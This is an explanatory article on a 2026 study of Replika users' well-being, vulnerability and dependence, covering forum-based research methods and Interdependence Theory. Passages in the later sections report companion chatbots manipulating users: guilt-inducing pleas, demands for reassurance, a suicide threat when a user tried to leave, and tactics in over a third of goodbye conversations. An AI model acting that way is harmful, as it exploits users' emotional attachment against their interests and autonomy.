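# The 2026 study of well-being and vulnerability among Replika users

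## What the study examined and what it reported

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for ongoing friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not its maker intended that use. Psychologists, marketing scholars and public-health researchers have been studying for some years whether such attachments do people good. In *Feeling Vulnerable With My AI Companion*, published in the November 2026 issue of *Psychology & Marketing*, Abboud, Pitardi and Marriott reported that these attachments can help and harm the same users. They linked some features of a companion to higher well-being, and others to a sense of exposure to harm that lowers it.

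### Replika and the people who use companions

Replika is one of the best-known companion apps. Luka, Inc. makes it, according to Mozilla's product review *Replika* (2024). Australia's online-safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, traces the name to the app's first purpose, letting people reconnect with a loved one who had died. Today a user designs a digital character, choosing its skin tone, clothes, hobbies and personality traits, and talks to it by text, voice message or call. The character's mood depends on what the user says, how often they get in touch and how many coins or gifts they give it. The gifts are in-app purchases.

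Users set the kind of relationship in the character's profile. Replika's *How do I change my relationship status* lists friend, romantic partner, sister or brother, and mentor. Only "friend" is free; the rest require a subscription to Replika Pro. According to Replika's page about the subscription, subscribers also get unblurred messages and photos (including romantic selfies), voice messages, role-play during calls and full control over the avatar. The company therefore sells romantic relationships with its companions by subscription and sets the terms. Its power over the companion is one of the things that Abboud and colleagues studied.

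Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?*, a reprint of a *Nature* feature from May 2025, reported that products such as Replika and the Chinese chatbot Xiaoice had been downloaded more than half a billion times. According to the companies, tens of millions of people used them every month. Replika launched in 2017, before sophisticated large language models (LLMs, the text-generating systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals) were available. All the main companion apps now use LLMs.

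How many people have a companion depends heavily on what one counts. Elon University (2026) announced on 2 September that 27% of American adults who use the internet have significant emotional or social interactions with LLMs. The definition behind the number is looser than that description. In Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a "companion user" is someone who uses LLMs at least occasionally and who, in the previous six months, had used AI for at least one of seven purposes:

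- entertainment
- telling the AI about their life and thoughts
- personal advice, for instance about a friendship or a big decision
- company in lonely moments
- talking through feelings or worries
- acting out situations that might come up
- romantic conversation

Someone who had once asked ChatGPT for a funny poem would qualify, because entertainment was one of the seven uses. It was also the most common, at 66% of the group, compared with 20% for loneliness and 9% for romantic chat. That works out to about 5% of adult internet users who had turned to AI when lonely and between 2% and 3% who had used it for romance, the uses closer to what most people would call companionship.

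The survey also mostly covers products other than Replika. The polling firm YouGov screened a matched sample of 4,031 adults between 18 and 22 May, and 1,000 qualified and completed the questionnaire (Rainie and Husser, 2026; the 27% is a weighted figure). Of these, 83% had used ChatGPT and 8% Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. Replika was not among the eleven chatbots on the form, and only 2% ticked "other". Nearly half, 45%, described AI as just a tool, like a search engine or a calculator. Findings about committed Replika users may therefore reveal little about most of the 27%.

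### The earlier research on friendship apps

Two of the three authors had already studied a similar question. In *One is the loneliest number… Two can be as bad as one*, which *Psychology & Marketing* put online in 2023, Marriott and Pitardi (2024) examined how "AI friendship apps" affect users' well-being and whether people become addicted to them. They read what users wrote and then tested the resulting ideas in a survey, and the 2026 study broadly follows the same method.

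For the first step, the researchers chose Replika, then the leading chatbot companion in Android's app store, with more than ten million downloads. They collected 321 posts from its Reddit forum between October and December 2022 and interviewed 21 users. Many described finding comfort in it, including a first-time mother whose partner worked all day and whose family lived far away. Others liked having a listener that was always there and did not judge them. Some were uneasy about the same qualities, and one forum member wrote of being "as lonely as before I started this AI adventure".

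For the second step, Marriott and Pitardi recruited American users of friendship apps through Prolific, an online panel. Six hundred people passed the screening within two hours, and 572 remained after a check for inattentive answers. The survey used statements such as "After chatting to my AI friend I feel more confident" to measure the well-being people felt they gained from the app, and statements such as "Not chatting to my AI friend is something I worry about" to measure addiction. "Addiction" here refers to a questionnaire score, not a diagnosis.

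The table gives standardised coefficients. A coefficient of 0.5 would mean that people who scored one standard deviation higher on a factor scored half a standard deviation higher on the outcome, with the other factors in the model held constant. "None" marks a link too weak to distinguish from zero.

| Factor | Link with well-being gained from the app | Link with addiction to the app |
|---|---|---|
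| Strength of the relationship with the AI | 0.719 | none |
| Fear of judgment | none | 0.456 |
| Belief that the AI is sentient | none | 0.183 |
| Loneliness | none | 0.108 |
| Constant availability | none | −0.130 |
| Warmth | none | −0.176 |
| Agreeableness | none | none |
| Well-being gained from the app | not applicable | 0.191 |

(For loneliness the running text of the paper has 0.181, apparently a slip in one place or the other.)

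A friend's constant availability and warmth were both associated with less addiction, although Marriott and Pitardi had expected availability to increase it and had thought warmth might too. They suggested that people who know a reply will come feel less need to keep checking, and that warmth makes for a healthier attachment.

Fear of judgment had the largest link with addiction, but this result is hard to interpret. In the interviews, people valued the AI because it did not judge them. But the sample item for fear of judgment, "I worry about how my AI friend evaluates me", measures nearly the opposite, a worry that the AI does judge them. The paper nonetheless discusses the result as though the absence of judgment drew people into overuse.

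The researchers' public conclusion was more negative than their results. In a University of Surrey press release, *Popular AI friendship apps may have negative effects on wellbeing* (2023), Pitardi said that friendship apps "may be doing more harm than good". Yet no factor in the model had a significant negative link with well-being, and the model included no path from addiction to well-being. The survey does support a narrower concern, because people who felt they gained the most from the app tended to score higher on addiction, as did lonely people. The researchers called the work a snapshot in time and asked for longer studies.

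The later study addressed two gaps in the 2023 paper. In that paper, vulnerability mainly meant loneliness that users already had when they started using the app, and the company behind the app was not among the factors.

### The 2026 study

This account of the new study draws on its abstract, in the University of Surrey's research repository, and on press coverage. The peer-reviewed article is on pages 3190 to 3206 of volume 43, issue 11.

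People form relationships with AI companions to meet psychological and social needs, but these relationships can make them feel worse as well as better. Abboud and colleagues start from this dilemma and ask what characterises such relationships, how a user's vulnerability arises within them, and how it affects well-being. Vulnerability here means a user's sense of being exposed to harm within the relationship. Even a cheerful person with many friends could feel it if they cared about a companion that someone else could suddenly change.

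The evidence comes from two samples. One is a set of 1,131 online posts, which the authors studied by netnography, a way of studying a community through what its members write online. The other is a survey of 610 people. To connect the two they used Interdependence Theory, which explains a relationship by how far each party's outcomes depend on the other and on the alternatives. (The figure 1,131 invites a mix-up. By coincidence, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed exactly 1,131 *users* of Character.AI in a separate study of companions and well-being.)

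In the main result, the companion's warmth and availability create what the authors call a "positive" dependence, in which the user's reliance on the companion reduces vulnerability and is associated with higher well-being. But the AI's emotional abilities and the control that a third party, the company, has over the companion are both associated with a stronger perception of power imbalance, a state in which one party can affect the other's outcomes much more than the reverse. That perception is associated with more vulnerability and lower well-being.

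The paper uses "positive" in two senses, which can confuse readers new to such papers. Power imbalance "positively influencing vulnerability" means that it raises vulnerability, which is bad for the user. "Positive" dependence, in the paper's preceding sentence, means dependence that is good for the user.

Warmth and availability also appeared benign in the 2023 study, though the outcome there was addiction and neither had a detectable link with well-being. The larger change is that the 2026 paper does not treat dependence as a harm in itself, whereas the 2023 paper treated heavy reliance on the app as the problem to explain. In the 2026 paper, relying on a warm and available companion can be good for people, and harm comes from who holds the power. It therefore advises developers to build in protective features and collaborate more with users.

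### What Kommersant reported

The press coverage is a short column, *Близость по запросу* ("Intimacy on Demand"), written for the Russian radio station Kommersant FM by its editor Anna Kuletskaya and published on 23 November 2026 (Кулецкая, 2026). She describes a recent paper in *Psychology & Marketing* based on more than 1,000 Reddit discussions of Replika and the answers of 600 Americans who talk to its companions. She writes that users' well-being was higher when the bot seemed more caring and emotionally responsive, but so was their anxiety about being unable to control the relationship. Her example is a technical adjustment by the developer that makes a virtual friend suddenly answer coldly, after which some users go through something close to a breakup.

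Kuletskaya gives neither the paper's title nor its authors, but the description closely matches the paper by Abboud and colleagues. The journal and month are the same, and both accounts include a finding of comfort alongside a lack of control. Kuletskaya's figures of "more than 1,000" posts and "600" people also fit the paper's 1,131 posts and 610 people. The only other serious candidate is the 2023 paper, which also used Replika's Reddit forum and started from 600 Americans. But it had 321 posts, reported nothing comparable about control, and was three years old by then.

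That resemblance matters for the details that appear only in the column. The abstract by Abboud and colleagues doesn't name a website, app or country. Only Kuletskaya says that the posts came from Reddit, that they concerned Replika and that the respondents were American users of it. These details are plausible, since two of the authors had worked with the same forum and country before, but the overlap also means that Kuletskaya could have confused the two papers.

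Even if the column is right about the forum, some of the 610 participants may not have been Replika users. In the earlier survey, only 220 of the 572 respondents (38.5%) named Replika as their app. Another 28.3% used Kuki, a general chatbot, and some used Woebot or Wysa, which offer a form of therapy. Yet when Marriott and Pitardi compared their paper with others, they listed Replika as the only app studied. A journalist summarising a similar design could easily make the same simplification.

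Kuletskaya's column lists emotional responsiveness among the things associated with higher well-being, but the abstract by Abboud and colleagues places the AI's emotional abilities on the harmful side, along with company control.

For anyone who wants to act on the study this is a serious difference. If Kuletskaya's version is correct, a single quality of the companion brings both the comfort and the unease, and a developer cannot reduce one without giving up some of the other. On the authors' version the two come from different qualities. A developer could then, at least in principle, keep a companion warm and available while toning down its displays of emotion, and a regulator worried about harm would have a reason to look at those displays. (Both inferences assume that the links are causal.)

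The disagreement may be partly about vocabulary. "Emotionally responsive" is a reasonable everyday term for warmth, which the 2023 paper described as perceived trustworthiness, friendliness and helpfulness, and treated as closely related to empathy. "Emotional abilities" might mean something else, such as an apparent capacity to have feelings. In the 2023 results, warmth was associated with less addiction and belief in the AI's sentience with more, which roughly fits this distinction. But the abstract doesn't define emotional abilities, so the parallel is only suggestive.

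Both statements could also be true of the same data. People who find their companion emotionally skilled might report higher well-being overall because they enjoy its company, even if that skill also lowers their well-being by making the relationship feel lopsided. A columnist would naturally report the overall pattern, while the researchers, who were studying vulnerability, would stress the negative effect of unequal power.

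A different paper from the same journal can add to the confusion. Petrova (2026), in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, described its finding that companions that mimic emotional intelligence were associated with better mental health and weaker offline relationships. The mental health finding is very close to what Kuletskaya wrote.

The 2026 study's abstract is a more reliable source on the direction of the effect than Kuletskaya's radio column. The claim that emotionally responsive bots make people feel better comes from her column rather than the study.

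## How to read 1,131 online posts as evidence

Abboud and colleagues probably analysed the posts before running the survey, as Marriott and Pitardi did in their 2023 paper. If so, their model includes warmth, availability and company control because these came up repeatedly in users' posts. The model would then depend a good deal on how they chose and read the posts.

### From a forum to a list of themes

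Netnography is based on ethnography, in which researchers spend long periods among the people they study and try to understand them in their own terms. Its main advantage is that forum members bring up whatever is pleasing or bothering them without being prompted, including things a questionnaire's author might not have thought to ask about.

Two studies of "AI companions" on Reddit can be about quite different products, depending on which forum they use. *I tell him everything that I do*, a netnographic study of privacy and safety by Henriksen, Asadi and colleagues in Denmark and at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany, used r/Replika, an unofficial forum with about 79,000 members. The researchers expected people to write more freely there because most use pseudonyms. *My Boyfriend is AI*, by Pataranutaporn, Karny and colleagues (2025), used r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a forum for people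 with AI partners of any make. ChatGPT came up as the companion in 36.7% of the posts analysed and Replika in 1.6%.

Next the researcher collects posts, usually far more than anyone will read closely, and filters them. Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022), in *Too human and not human enough*, searched a nearly complete archive of r/Replika for words to do with mental health, from "lonely" to "panic attack". The search returned 742 posts. They removed six duplicates and empty posts, read the rest and dropped 154 that turned out to have nothing to do with mental health. That left 582, written between June 2017 and April 2021. (The Replika of those years combined an early language model with scripted dialogue, so the study is partly history by now.)

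Reddit restricted bulk downloads in June 2023, which has limited the posts that later researchers could collect. Henriksen and colleagues collected 1,993 posts in May 2024. About half were new posts from 2024, and the other half were the "top" posts of 2023, those readers had voted highest. Pataranutaporn and colleagues could get only top-ranked posts and collected 1,506.

Then comes coding. A code is a short label for what a passage is about. Suppose a researcher finds this post, which is invented:

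> I've been with Mara for six months today. I work nights and she's the only one who's up at 4 a.m. She always asks how the shift went, and she remembered my bad knee. Then on Tuesday they pushed an update and now she talks like a helpdesk. I didn't touch any settings, and I don't know who I'll get tomorrow.

The second sentence gets the code "availability". The third gets "warmth" because Mara asks about the shift and remembers the knee. "They pushed an update" gets "company control" because someone other than the user changed how Mara talks.

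Other coding choices are less obvious. Having nobody else awake at 4 a.m. could equally be a sign of loneliness. The detail about the knee might belong under the AI's emotional abilities, which Abboud and colleagues place on the harmful side, or under memory as a technical feature. The last sentence sounds like it describes an unequal relationship, though the writer never says so, and a coder who has just read about Interdependence Theory would probably be quicker to code it that way.

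Researchers record their codes and definitions in a codebook, revise it as they go and group related codes into themes. Henriksen and colleagues drafted theirs from 11 posts, and the final version had 25 main codes and 151 narrower ones. They discarded the codes unrelated to privacy or safety and sorted the rest into six themes, including the role of Replika's maker, Luka.

### Checking agreement between coders

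With this much judgement involved, a common check is to have two people code the same posts separately. Say they look for one theme in 100 posts:

| | Coder B marks it | Coder B does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A marks it | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Coder A does not | 5 | 55 | 60 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

They agree on 85 posts, so observed agreement is 0.85. Some of that would happen by luck. If each coder had scattered the same number of marks at random, both would mark a given post with probability 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.14, and both would leave it unmarked with probability 0.60 × 0.65 = 0.39. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.53. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the coders actually reached:

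κ = (0.85 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) ≈ 0.68

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as substantial agreement under a widely used convention.

Kappa drops sharply when a theme is rare. Suppose the coders again disagree on 15 posts, split 10 to 5, but both mark the theme in only 3 posts and neither does in 82. Observed agreement is still 0.85. Chance agreement is now 0.81, because two coders who rarely mark a theme will agree on most posts by chance. Kappa therefore falls to about 0.21.

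*Me and My Bot* (Fabes, 2026) attributes kappas of 0.47 to 0.60 among three language models, which coded 5,504 posts from eight companion forums, to the rarity of the codes. That explanation doesn't work well for the code that recorded whether a post was about the writer's own relationship with a bot. The answers split 45% to 55%, so neither was rare. All three models agreed on only 60% of the posts, and the question seems to have been hard for them to code.

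The amount of material that both coders coded also matters. Henriksen and colleagues report a kappa of 0.719, then 0.805 after they had discussed their disagreements and refined the codebook. Each figure comes from two posts. A post in their study includes its comments, around 40 on average, so the coders made more than two decisions each time, but two conversations are still weak evidence that the other 107 were coded reliably.

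Some researchers don't calculate kappa. In the study by Laestadius and colleagues, one person coded every post, two others independently coded a further 20 before each weekly meeting, and the team talked until they agreed. In *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) left kappa out for their interviews because they wanted to bring out several readings of a passage. Omitting kappa is reasonable if the aim is to understand an experience, but harder to defend once a researcher starts counting.

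Pataranutaporn and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to label the posts, then counted the results. As a check, they repeated the labeling with a small OpenAI model. Where a post could have several labels, the overlap between the models averaged 0.51, meaning that they agreed on only about half of the labels that either one chose. The study's percentages are best read as rough estimates, even though it reports them with decimal places.

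### Deciding when to stop

Researchers usually stop coding at "saturation", the point where further posts produce no new codes. Henriksen and colleagues reached it after 111 posts and 4,401 comments, and left the rest of their 1,993 posts uncoded.

Saturation is a judgement about whether the list of experiences is complete, and a small sample can easily miss a rare one. If 1 post in 200 describes a particular harm, a random draw of 111 posts has a 57% chance of containing no example of it (0.995 to the power of 111). For a random draw of 1,131 posts, the chance is about 0.3%. The larger number of posts that Abboud and colleagues studied therefore mainly reduces the chance of missing rare experiences, provided that they read all the posts with equal care. It does not make the people who wrote the posts any more typical of Replika users.

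### What posts can and cannot establish

Posts are good evidence that an experience occurs and of the words people use for it. For example, members of r/Replika use the abbreviation PUB for "post-update blues", the low mood they feel after an update changes their companion. A researcher writing a questionnaire from scratch might not have thought to ask about it.

Online posts are poor evidence of how common anything is among users. Laestadius and colleagues found 218 posts with negative or harmful experiences and 144 with positive ones. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found a clear net benefit in 25.4% of posts and clear net harm in 3.0%. These results can't be compared as rates because the teams selected posts differently. The first team searched for words like "depressed" and "suicidal", while the second took the most popular posts from a forum set up to support people in relationships with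 AI. The products and definitions also differed. Both teams warn about who is missing from their data.

Another problem is that posts can leave out relevant facts about the people who wrote them. In the r/MyBoyfriendIsAI study, 71% of posts mentioned no harm, but this doesn't show that 71% of users suffered none. The paper says at one point that 72.1% of users are single, but its detailed results show that this group also includes posts that don't mention a human partner. The subreddit's moderators also ban discussion of whether AI is sentient, so a shortage of posts on that subject doesn't show what members believe.

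Many posts on companion forums aren't about a relationship. Fabes searched with terms such as "soulmate" and "my Replika", which should have favoured personal stories, but only 45% of the 5,504 posts concerned the writer's own bot. Only 970 posts, or 18%, were also mainly about the relationship. The rest covered bugs, subscriptions, role-play and other topics. If Abboud and colleagues had collected posts with the same mix and no further filtering, about 200 of their 1,131 would be mainly about the writer's relationship with their own bot.

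A post usually records one moment, so it is weak evidence about causes. Someone who writes that a companion cured their loneliness may be right, but they can't know how they would have felt without it. Lonely people in the study by Laestadius and colleagues generally described themselves as lonely before they found Replika, so a forum full of lonely users doesn't prove that the app isolates people. Researchers can get closer to a causal answer by comparing what the same people wrote before and after they started using a companion, as Yuan and colleagues did with Reddit users.

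### Who writes, and when

People who post publicly about an AI partner are a self-selected group. In *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), an interview study that recruited only through Reddit, the researchers expected their sample to lean towards English speakers who are comfortable online and take part in these communities publicly. Such a sample is unlikely to include people who chat with a companion for ten minutes before bed and then forget about it, or who got bored and deleted the app.

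Some of those who do post write a great deal. The 582 posts that Laestadius and colleagues analysed came from 500 usernames, so no small group dominated. Lee and colleagues collected 41,867 posts and comments from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI by starting with top and new posts, then gathering other things the same users had written. This gives a fuller picture of individuals but probably gives more weight to the talkative ones. In their abstract, Abboud and colleagues report 1,131 posts but not how many people wrote them, so the posts could have come from a thousand people or from two hundred.

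The timing of posts can distort the picture even more. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o, an older model that many users had become attached to. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that 27.2% of all posts on that forum over the following week complained about the new version, the loss of the old one or missing conversations. About 400 of those 1,332 posts involved some emotional engagement with the chatbot. Laestadius and colleagues likewise saw more distraught posts after every major Replika update. Henriksen and colleagues collected top posts from 2023, the year Luka restricted erotic role-play.

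A researcher who collects posts in such a period will find company control everywhere, but might hardly notice it in a quiet spring. The theme is real in both cases, but how important it appears depends on when the posts were collected. Anyone weighing the 1,131 posts should check the article's methods section for the collection dates, the selection rule and how many people wrote the posts.

### Quoting people who did not volunteer

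Forum members have agreed to let strangers read their posts, but they have hardly agreed to appear in a journal. A pseudonym protects them less than it seems to, because anyone can paste a quoted sentence into a search engine and find the username, along with whatever else that person has written about their marriage or mental health.

Laestadius and colleagues summarised or paraphrased posts and used only very short quotations. Henriksen and colleagues reworded quotations while keeping their meaning, and share an anonymised dataset only on request. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) has an appendix of anonymised case summaries with no verbatim language. Pataranutaporn and colleagues, however, quoted members at length and planned to publish their dataset, on the grounds that the forum is public and its members use pseudonyms.

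Paraphrasing the posts protects the people who wrote them, but readers can't compare a paraphrase with the original and have to take the coding largely on trust. That seems justified given how intimate the material is.

### The Surrey themes in other studies

The three forum studies cover many of the same topics as the study by Abboud and colleagues, but only Henriksen and colleagues call their work netnographic.

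| Theme in the 2026 study | Laestadius and colleagues | Henriksen and colleagues | Pataranutaporn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Users feel loved and supported | Empathy and good advice | Caring, supportive partners |
| Availability | A friend who won't leave | Undivided attention | Always-available support, in 11.9% of posts |
| Emotional abilities | The AI seems to have needs, and users feel guilty | The relationship feels mutual | Partners seem empathetic and human-like |
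| Company control | Updates, and free features moved behind a paywall | Updates, filters and distrust of Luka | Model changes, and fear of rising prices |
| Power imbalance | Implied | Named by the researchers | Implied |

Warmth and availability appear mostly as comforts, in line with the 2026 findings. Several suicidal users in the oldest study described Replika as a significant help. It helped by keeping people company, and few credited its mental-health exercises. In the r/MyBoyfriendIsAI posts, reduced loneliness was the most frequently reported benefit, at 12.2%.

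Laestadius and colleagues give the most detail on emotional abilities. Replika told users that it was lonely and had missed them, and some users came to feel responsible for it. One pictured their companion sitting by her phone, waiting. Another felt extreme guilt at having "raised" a depressed Replika. The researchers called this pattern emotional dependence, meaning an excessive attachment that people keep up even though it distresses them.

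This makes it easier to see how an AI's apparent feelings could leave a user on the weaker side of a relationship. It is also hard to reconcile with the neat division between warmth and emotional abilities in the abstract by Abboud and colleagues. Laestadius and colleagues thought the same imitation of human feeling produced both the support and the distress, and doubted whether a developer could remove one and keep the other. Their view is closer to the one in Kuletskaya's radio column.

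The studies agree most clearly about company control. When Luka moved free features into its paid subscription in late 2020, some users who couldn't afford it wrote about losing a friend, and a few mentioned self-harm. Members of r/Replika quoted by Henriksen's team later described themselves as "test bunnies" for the developers. On r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, 16.7% of posts were about coping with model updates and loss.

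In their discussion, Henriksen and colleagues use the phrase "power imbalance" to describe the tension between talking to an intimate partner and talking to an app that a third party controls. This is their interpretation of what users wrote, and a fair one, though the same users also customise their companions, steer them with carefully chosen words and can delete them.

The three studies show that these themes exist, but none tests the links that Abboud and colleagues propose between the themes, vulnerability and well-being. The studies are also less independent than they might seem. Two of them used r/Replika, as did Marriott and Pitardi in 2023 and, if Kuletskaya is right, Abboud and colleagues, so some of the same people may be in several datasets. The posts from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, whose members mostly write about ChatGPT, are better evidence that these themes extend beyond one app.

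## How dependence and power could produce both benefit and harm

Abboud and colleagues used Interdependence Theory, which the social psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley developed in the 1950s, to explain how one relationship could do the same person both good and harm. Forum posts can show which features of a companion matter to users, but not how a relationship could have both effects.

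In *The Social Psychology of Groups* (1959), Thibaut and Kelley analyzed how each combination of two people's possible actions gives each person an outcome, made up of rewards and costs. If one friend phones another at 4 a.m. and the other answers, the caller gains company and the other loses sleep. Each person has some control over the other's outcomes, and the theory uses the pattern of that control to explain much of what happens between them. Thibaut and Kelley deliberately left open what counts as a reward, so a kind message from a chatbot counts if it pleases the person reading it.

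### Satisfaction and dependence

People judge their outcomes against two standards. The *comparison level* is what a person has come to expect from relationships, or, in the words of the communication textbook A First Look, "the threshold above which an outcome seems attractive". The *comparison level for alternatives* is the best that the person could get elsewhere, which may mean being alone. This gives two simple formulas:

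Satisfaction = outcomes − comparison level

Dependence = outcomes − comparison level for alternatives

The invented night-shift worker's companion, Mara, began to talk like a helpdesk after an update. Suppose that Mara used to provide outcomes worth 8 on some scale, that the worker expects 5 from a relationship, and that the best alternative, texting a friend who answers in the morning, is worth 3. The first two rows of the table show the update's effect, and the other two each change one more thing.

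| Situation | Outcomes | Expectations | Best alternative | Satisfaction | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 8 | 5 | 3 | +3 | +5 |
| After the update | 4 | 5 | 3 | −1 | +1 |
| After the update, if expectations had risen | 4 | 7 | 3 | −3 | +1 |
| No update, but the friend drifts away | 8 | 5 | 1 | +3 | +7 |

After the update the worker is unhappy but stays, because even the new Mara is better than anything else on offer at 4 a.m.

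The third row matters because expectations come partly from experience. Months with a companion that is never tired or cross could raise a user's expectations, so the same update would hurt more.

In the last row, dependence rises although the app has not improved, which is a real possibility with companions. The study that Petrova described linked emotionally intelligent chatbots to weaker offline relationships. If the chatbots cause that weakening, they make users more dependent by leaving them with worse alternatives. A high dependence score can therefore mean that the companion is very good or that the rest of the person's life is rather empty.

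Dependence in this sense also differs from addiction. The formula does not include craving or loss of control, and someone could depend heavily on a companion while using it for ten minutes a day. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports that a recent review of 12 studies found meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots but no convincing evidence of a distinct behavioural addiction.

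### Why unhappy people stay

Outcomes and alternatives don't fully explain why people stay. In *Commitment and Satisfaction in Romantic Associations*, Rusbult (1980) added what a person has already put into the relationship, such as time, secrets and money, which they would lose by leaving. This is the investment model:

Commitment = outcomes + investments − alternatives

Suppose the night-shift worker has invested 4 in Mara, and after the update meets someone at work whose company is worth 5. Dependence is now 4 − 5 = −1, so by Thibaut and Kelley's formula the worker should leave. But commitment, which also counts the investment, is still 4 + 4 − 5 = +3. Rusbult wrote that large investments and poor alternatives can "trap" people in relationships that make them unhappy.

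To test the model, Rusbult asked 171 students to imagine themselves in a story. In the women's version, Sarah's boyfriend has moved away and another man is interested in her. The details varied between students: the boyfriend was 60 or 1,000 miles away, the rival was more or less attractive, and the couple had been together for a month or a year. In one version, Sarah would feel compelled to quit her job if she dated the rival, because her boss was her boyfriend's father.

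Commitment, the sum of three nine-point ratings, averaged about 2.2 points higher when the rival was unappealing. It was about 2 points higher when the couple had been together for a year and the job was at stake than when they had been together for only a month. The greater distance made students less satisfied with the relationship but had no clear effect on their commitment. An imagined romance is weak evidence about real ones, but Rusbult's second study surveyed people in real relationships and found broadly the same pattern, with drawbacks again having little effect on commitment.

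If that holds for companions, an app could become much less pleasant before its committed users left. Gnewuch, whose team found that a sense of ownership deepened people's bonds with their chatbots, told Communications of the ACM that users are "locked into a relationship" because they cannot move a companion to another provider.

Djufril, Frampton and Knobloch-Westerwick studied commitment among 29 people who said they were in a romantic relationship with Replika. The participants, aged 16 to 72 and mostly men, came from online Replika communities and answered open-ended questions in writing. Petrova (2025) reported in *New study finds users are marrying and having virtual children with AI* that some had "married" their companions or role-played pregnancies. The Debrief's *She was and is pregnant with my babies* adds that the researchers used the investment model to interpret these rituals.

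The answers fit its terms quite well. Replika made one woman feel valued, which her exes had not done, so it gave her a better outcome than her past alternatives. Others had human partners who were physically or emotionally distant. Participants had confided past trauma and suicidal thoughts, an investment they couldn't easily repeat with someone else. Another woman wanted any future human partner to resemble her Replika, so her comparison level for human partners seems to have risen, as in the third row of the table.

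Nearly all the participants were badly upset when Replika's developers removed erotic role-play in 2023, yet many stayed with their companions. This looks like the trap Rusbult described, in which people stay in a relationship because of what they have invested in it. But users who had quit in disgust were unlikely to be in the sample, so the study can't show how many users stayed or whether their investments were the reason.

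### The two chains

In the beneficial chain that Abboud and colleagues propose, warmth and availability create dependence, dependence reduces vulnerability, and well-being rises.

Under the formula, a warm and always available companion gives people better outcomes, which increase dependence if their alternatives stay the same. Better outcomes also increase satisfaction, so a warm companion could make people feel better without any change in their vulnerability.

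The study linked greater dependence to lower vulnerability, contrary to what Interdependence Theory suggests. In that theory, the more a person would lose by leaving a relationship, the more the other party can make them put up with, so dependence ought to leave people feeling more vulnerable.

One explanation is that vulnerability depends on how likely a loss seems as well as on how large it would be. This can be illustrated with a calculation that is not part of the study. If the worker's dependence on Mara is 5 and the worker sees a 2% chance of losing her, the expected loss is 5 × 0.02 = 0.1. If the worker sees a 40% chance, the expected loss rises to 2, though the dependence is the same. A companion that has answered kindly every night for six months gives its user some reason to think the chance of losing it is small. Marriott and Pitardi offered a similar explanation in 2023 for why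 people with a constantly available AI friend scored lower on addiction.

This could be why the authors call such dependence "positive". The word would then describe reliance on something that seems reliable, much as a person can depend on a steady spouse without feeling at risk.

In the harmful chain, emotional abilities and company control make the relationship seem unequal, which increases vulnerability and lowers well-being. Company control fits the same explanation because a worker who realises that strangers can change Mara without asking would think the chance of losing Mara is higher than 2%.

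If this explanation is right, the two chains interact. Company control should trouble the most dependent users most, because they have the most to lose, and dependence that felt safe could cause anxiety once a user stopped trusting the company. The abstract does not mention such a combined effect. It would be risky for a developer to consider only the beneficial chain and act as if more dependence were always better for users.

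### Why emotional ability might make a relationship feel unequal

It is much less clear why a companion's emotional abilities would make the relationship seem unequal, and the abstract gives no reason. The explanations here are interpretations supported by evidence from other studies.

A companion's displays of emotion may give it leverage over the user. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, and 13 also shared parts of their chats. After one woman said good morning, her companion asked whether she really loved him and kept asking no matter how she answered. When a student mentioned being tired of studying, his companion wondered whether he would stop talking to it once life improved, and he immediately asked what was worrying it. When another participant tried to break up, her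 companion threatened suicide.

Messages like these make it harder to leave, and so give the chatbot a way to affect the user's outcomes. They may be common. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that in research by De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School, bots used at least one manipulation tactic in more than 37% of conversations in which users said they were leaving.

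The most alarming case, in which a companion threatened suicide, is less typical than it sounds because the companion was user-made and based on a book character with a mental illness. Chen and Hiniker also recruited some participants from among people who had already posted about their experiences, so dramatic stories are probably overrepresented.

Another possibility is that an emotionally skilled companion gets people to reveal more than they otherwise would. One Replika user told Chen and Hiniker that she felt closer to her companion the more it learned about her. Friends normally confide in each other, so each has some reason to be careful with what the other has revealed, but a chatbot has no secrets of its own to share.

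People may also need to see emotional ability in a companion before they see it as a party to the relationship, one that could hold more power than they do. Once a companion seems to have feelings, the user has someone to lose and sees the company's settings as interference with a partner. A researcher quoted in Annenberg School for Communication's *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?* described a feeling that Replika and its user could live out their romance fully if the company did not intrude. On this account, emotional ability and company control produce the same result together, and a survey might find a link between each of them and that result.

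None of these explanations is certain enough to predict the result. A companion that claims to need its user could just as well make the user feel powerful. The woman whose companion kept asking for reassurance came to think he might need company more than users do.

Chen and Hiniker's study also casts some doubt on whether availability is benign. They list a companion's claims that it is always there among the behaviours that foster co-dependency, along with its pleas for care. When one Replika user worried about ending up alone, her companion's reply included "you have me", and from then on she saw it more as a person than as a tool. The reply conveys warmth, availability and emotional skill at once, so it would be hard to say which chain it belongs to.

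### Whether the theory fits a chatbot

Interdependence Theory describes parties who can each affect how the other fares. A human friend loses sleep by answering a 4 a.m. phone call, but Mara, a program with no known stake in the relationship, loses nothing that anyone knows of by replying. Thibaut and Kelley's scheme includes outcomes for both parties, so half of them are missing here.

Dogruel and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 Replika users for *Beyond Human Bonds*. The users described their companions as supportive and nonjudgmental. Their relationships developed in stages much like those of human relationships, and grew more intimate as users disclosed more about themselves. The relationships were often asymmetrical, but users didn't seem to mind, since they gained emotionally and didn't expect a mutual exchange. They also noticed that their companions forgot things, but this did little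 to hinder the relationship.

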